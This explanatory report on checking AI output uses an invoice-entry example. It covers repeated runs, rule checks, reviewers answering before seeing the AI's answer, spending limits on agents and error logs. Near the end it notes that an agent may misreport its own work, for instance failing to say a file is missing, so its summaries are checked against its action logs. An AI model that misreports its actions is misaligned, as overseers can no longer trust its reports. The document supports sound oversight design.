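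The invoice example assumed that the 8,000 automated entries contained 10 of the 50 errors. If the AI's confidence did not help predict errors, they would contain 40. The supervisor would catch 8 of the other 10, so 42 errors would get through instead of 18. The monthly cost would be $23,780, more than with any of the other designs. Selective automation lets fewer errors through than reviewing everything only if the automated entries contain no more than 31 of the 50 errors.

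The AI's confidence can also be right on average but wrong for one group of cases. Suppose one supplier sends ten invoices a month, and the AI confidently misreads every one. Ten errors among 8,000 entries barely change the average, so the AI still looks well calibrated. A supervisor who reviewed every entry and had a 30% chance of noticing each error would have a 97% chance of noticing at least one, and could then find the rest. If she checked only a random 5% of the automated entries, there would be a 40% chance that the sample included any of the ten.

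She can reduce this risk by including at least one automated entry from every supplier in each month's sample. Checking these entries thoroughly is likely to reveal an error that affects all of a supplier's invoices. With 600 suppliers and five minutes per check, that would take 50 hours a month. Some entries should also go to a person however confident the AI is, such as the first invoice from a new supplier or any change of bank account. For the largest payments, a clerk can make a separate entry without seeing the AI's, because someone who reads the invoice afresh may notice a mistake even when the AI reports no doubt.

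## Methods of checking that suit AI errors

If a clerk enters an invoice without seeing the AI's version, comparing the two can expose almost any kind of error, but the company then pays someone to do all the work again. Cheaper checks catch only some kinds of error, so the choice between them depends on which kinds the AI tends to make.

### Asking again, or asking another model

Schneier and Sanders suggested asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and its errors on three runs are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least two runs are wrong, which has a probability of

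3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. If all three runs fail on the same cases, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. If half of the errors are shared, so that every run fails on the same 5% of cases, a majority of three is wrong 5.8% of the time, and no number of extra runs can bring this below 5%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that such a floor exists whenever some cases mislead most of the voters. It also gives a formula for how many independent votes a set of n correlated votes is worth:

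effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × γ)

where γ is the correlation between votes. At a correlation of 0.5, three runs are worth 1.5 independent ones, and a thousand are worth about 2.

Repeated runs therefore catch errors that vary between runs but miss those that repeat, which seem to be common on short tasks such as reading an invoice. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether a model's reasoning mode affects how often errors repeat. Two openly available models answered five sets of problems eight times each, with the mode on and off. On one set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the smaller model matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it, and matches were more common with reasoning in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also made errors rarer, so majority voting was not clearly less useful overall. Giving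 more weight to confident answers did not beat a simple majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and problem set.

Agreement between runs can also give false assurance. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), GPT-4.1 answered difficult science questions 50 times each. For 77% of the questions, at least 80% of the answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and some questions may have had a faulty answer key. Still, *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites research in which detectors that rely on disagreement did worse than chance at finding repeated errors.

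Changing the question may expose some of these errors. Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 questions, and a smaller version of GPT-4.1 gave the same majority answer in every order on only 35% of them. Some of its agreement had come from the options' positions in the list. This supports Schneier and Sanders's advice to vary the wording rather than repeat the exact question.

ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports that in a 2026 survey by the research company GWI, 36% of UK business leaders said they cross-checked AI output with a different AI tool, and 29% said they verified output most of the time. Kim and colleagues found that different models often share errors, so agreement between two tools is limited evidence that an answer is right. Disagreement is more useful, because if two tools give different amounts for the same invoice, at least one is wrong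 and a person should look at it.

The instructions to the second model also matter. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gave two models manuscripts containing 145 known errors. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to verify the content. Neither found any of the errors that reversed a trend. A manager who pastes a report into a chatbot and asks for comments may therefore get a fluent review that misses most of the mistakes.

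Running a model again takes computing time but little staff time. According to *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), such checks typically need three to five full answers. Another method needs less computing: a second model processes the first model's answer once, and the check measures how improbable the words are according to the second model. Companies can also stop repeating a question once the answers agree, which in Ding's simulation took 60% fewer runs with no increase in errors.

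### Rules that need no judgement

Software can test some properties of an entry without judgement. It can check that the lines of an invoice add up to the total, and look for a matching order or an earlier payment of the same invoice. Mitchell and colleagues, who list more than 20 ways to support human oversight, recommend such automated checks as a supplement to human review. The checks suit errors that are rare and look plausible, because a rule tests every entry in the same way, however many there are.

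International bank account numbers contain two check digits that depend on all the other characters. A single wrong digit always makes the check fail, and a random set of changes gets through only about once in 97 times. The check would catch most account numbers that have the right length but one or two wrong digits in the middle, an error that models seem prone to. It would not catch a supplier's old account number, which is still valid. To catch that, the software has to compare the entry with a list of accounts that a person has confirmed and the AI cannot change.

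Confirming that a cited source exists is a similar check. It catches invented cases like those in *Mata v. Avianca* but misses real sources that do not apply. The models in the Colombian test made both kinds of error, citing some legal rules that did not exist and others that were real but did not apply. Manrique and colleagues also cite research in which commercial legal tools that look up their sources still answered between 17% and 33% of questions incorrectly.

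The main drawbacks are the work of writing the rules and keeping them up to date, and the time spent on false alarms. A rule that wrongly flags 1% of correct entries would send the supervisor about 100 needless queries a month, twice the number of errors the AI makes. A company can estimate how many errors a rule would catch and how many false alarms it would raise by running it on old invoices whose errors it already knows.

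### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Some errors take human judgement to find, but a reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may be swayed too much by it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's. This should catch errors that a person would not make alone but might accept from a machine. It also leaves a record of both answers for later audits.

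The evidence for having people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which making people commit first, or withholding the AI's answer, reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But it also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three measures of this type did not reduce bias in judgements of how likely psychiatric patients were to be violent. People who see the AI's answer first do not always defer to it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that a second reader would overturn a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from an AI as when it came from a person.

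*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group consulted it from the start of each case, and the other answered first and then consulted it. The AI-first group scored 85% and the answer-first group 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. Among doctors who followed the instructions, answering first took 723 seconds per case, compared with 631 for consulting the AI first.

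The AI alone had the highest average score in this trial, so doctors usually gained by following it. Because the researchers planted no errors, the trial can't show how well committing to an answer before seeing the AI's protects people when the AI is wrong. A company has the most reason to pay for the extra time where an error would be expensive and its reviewers are good at the task.

Doctors in the trial's commit-first group pasted their answers into the system together with the case. The system was told to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but in a sample of cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's own 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. Software should therefore hide the reviewer's answer from the AI until both have answered.

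A lighter method is to ask reviewers a question before they approve something. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some answered what-if questions about changing a step, some did both, and some did neither. Those who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was significant only when compared with the what-if group, not with those who got no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for participants' traits, the odds of a correct verdict were lower with the assumptions questions than with none. Doing both exercises brought no clear benefit. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful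 than the assumptions questions, although the what-if questions worked less well, so companies should not choose such prompts by asking staff which ones they like.

### Showing evidence and doubt

Reviewers can check more if each check takes less effort. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the AI's answer was easier than doing the task unaided. Following a link to the exact line of an invoice is usually easier than doing the task unaided, but working through a long account of the AI's reasoning often is not.

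Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, linked a chatbot's claims about website visitors to the analysis behind them. Suppose the chatbot reports that 31.3% of users abandoned their purchase. A reader who points at the figure sees that 67.3% of South African mobile visitors put something in their basket and 36% went on to the checkout. The 31.3% is the difference between the two, so it is a share of all South African mobile visitors, not just those who put something in their basket. In two experiments with 90 participants each, people rated correct claims as more accurate with these links than with no explanation, and in the experiment that included errors they rated wrong claims as less accurate. The links help with errors in how the AI reached a figure, such as using the wrong group of visitors. They would not help if the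 underlying data were wrong.

Showing the AI's uncertainty has less support. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants saw either one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, highlights on uncertain words, or no sign of uncertainty. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Highlighted words made people agree with the AI more often, and scores for each step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. The scores came from a small, older model that was often overconfident when wrong. Better scores might help more, but a company should test whether a display changes what reviewers catch before adding it.

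### Limits on what an agent can do

All these checks come too late if an AI agent has already sent the payment. A company can instead restrict what the agent is able to do. Such limits cap the damage from every kind of error, including kinds that nobody has anticipated, though they don't detect errors. If the agent can pay at most $2,000 at a time and $20,000 a day, its mistaken payments can't exceed $20,000 on any day. The drawback is that staff must handle payments over $2,000 themselves.

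Mitchell and colleagues recommend specifying which actions need approval and asking people to review only those. If an agent asks for permission at every step, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading the requests. The agent can instead finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes at once, so the reviewer can judge related actions together.

Reversible actions give reviewers more time to catch errors. An agent can schedule a payment for its due date instead of sending it at once, or archive a file instead of deleting it. The company should enforce these limits in the payment and file systems, since an agent may not follow instructions reliably. An agent's account of its work can also be wrong, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing its summaries with the raw log of its actions. Staff can also delete a file, ask the agent to summarise it, and check whether the agent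 reports that it is missing. Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on earlier research on automation and do not test how well these measures work on agents.

The supervisor can then widen the agent's permissions in stages. At first, the agent at the invoice desk would only prepare payments, and she would approve each one. After 3,000 thoroughly checked payments in a row with no error, she could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.1%. The agent could then pay small invoices from known suppliers by itself. That record would be weak evidence about large or foreign invoices, which need a trial of their own. After an update, the agent should go back a stage.

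### A log that teaches staff the error profile

When the supervisor corrects an entry without recording the error, only she learns from it. An error log should record what the AI entered, the right answer, the supplier and type of invoice, the version of the AI, and how the error was found. Errors found in a random sample show how often the AI goes wrong, while other errors partly reflect where people looked. If the supervisor reads only foreign invoices closely, the log will make the AI seem worse at foreign invoices than at others, even if it isn't.

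A log can reveal a strong pattern quickly. Suppose the AI makes 50 errors in a month, 30 of them on one supplier's invoices, and the supervisor finds 15 of the 50. About nine of her 15 entries would name that supplier. She could then search for the same mistake in the supplier's other invoices, and the company could write a rule to catch it or a warning for new staff. If the 50 errors involved 50 different suppliers and had unrelated causes, the log would take much longer to show anything useful.

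The people who fill in the log also need a reason to do it well. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight university tutors who were followed for three months. As part of their normal job, the tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students and commented on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments had any effect.

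In the ninth week, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter the conversations, save some for later, share them with other tutors and send messages to students. The researchers also gave tutors feedback on their comments and revised the assistant's instructions based on those comments. Tutors most valued the filter, which let them choose what to review, and the sharing feature, which gave them a sense of community. However, the assistant changed only once in response to their comments, and tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered.

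The tutors also had no agreed standard for what counted as an error. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can fix this, because someone in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave. The study was small, gave tutors only about three weeks with the new features and did not measure how many errors they caught. Even so, its practical lesson for an error log is that the company should define errors before staff start to record them, and tell staff what it changed as a result of their reports.

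A log can also cover the reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, which may mean their attention is fading. Seeded errors test attention more directly. If attention is fading, the company could give reviewers a break, a different task or some practice without the AI. But logging reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and they can inflate their review times.

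### Which errors would still get through

Suppose the company at the invoice desk uses these methods together. The AI enters every invoice twice, with its instructions worded differently, and software applies the fixed rules. The supervisor reviews large and uncertain entries, any that a rule flags, and any on which the two runs disagree. She also checks one entry from each supplier every month, and the company holds payments until she has finished. If she catches 80% of the errors in the entries she reads, the month's 50 errors might divide like this:

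| Kind of error | Errors a month | Check that finds it | Average number that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order total instead of amount due, on one supplier's invoices | 30 | Monthly check of each supplier | 6 |
| Wrong digits | 8 | Fixed rules | 1 |
| Errors that vary between runs | 4 | Second run | 1 |
| Wrong tax treatment | 8 | Supervisor's review | 4 |

About 12 errors would get through, compared with 18 under selective automation alone. If the second run doubles the AI's price to $1,000 and the supervisor still works 160 hours, the monthly cost is about $12,600 plus the cost of writing the rules. Selective automation alone costs $14,420. Having a clerk enter every invoice separately would still be cheaper, at $9,400, as long as the clerk and the AI rarely made the same mistake.

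The average of six for the first kind combines two very different outcomes. In four months out of five, the supervisor notices the mistake on the invoice she checks and corrects all 30. In the fifth, she misses it and all 30 get through. The rules don't catch the mistake, because the lines of the invoice add up to the order total, which also matches the order. The second run doesn't catch it either, because the layout misleads the AI both times.

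Of the four tax errors that get through, three are on small invoices that the AI was confident about, so nobody reads them. The supervisor reads the fourth and misses the error. The company could send her more small invoices, but each takes a few minutes to check, so the extra checks might cost more than the errors.

The AI and its reviewers can also make the same errors. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of photographs of the back of the eye, notes that settling disagreements between readers corrects an AI's errors only when the human readers do not make them too. If the company's tax guidance is out of date, the AI, the rules and the supervisor may all accept the same wrong amount. The mistake would then continue until someone who does not rely on that guidance, such as a tax inspector, looks at the invoices.
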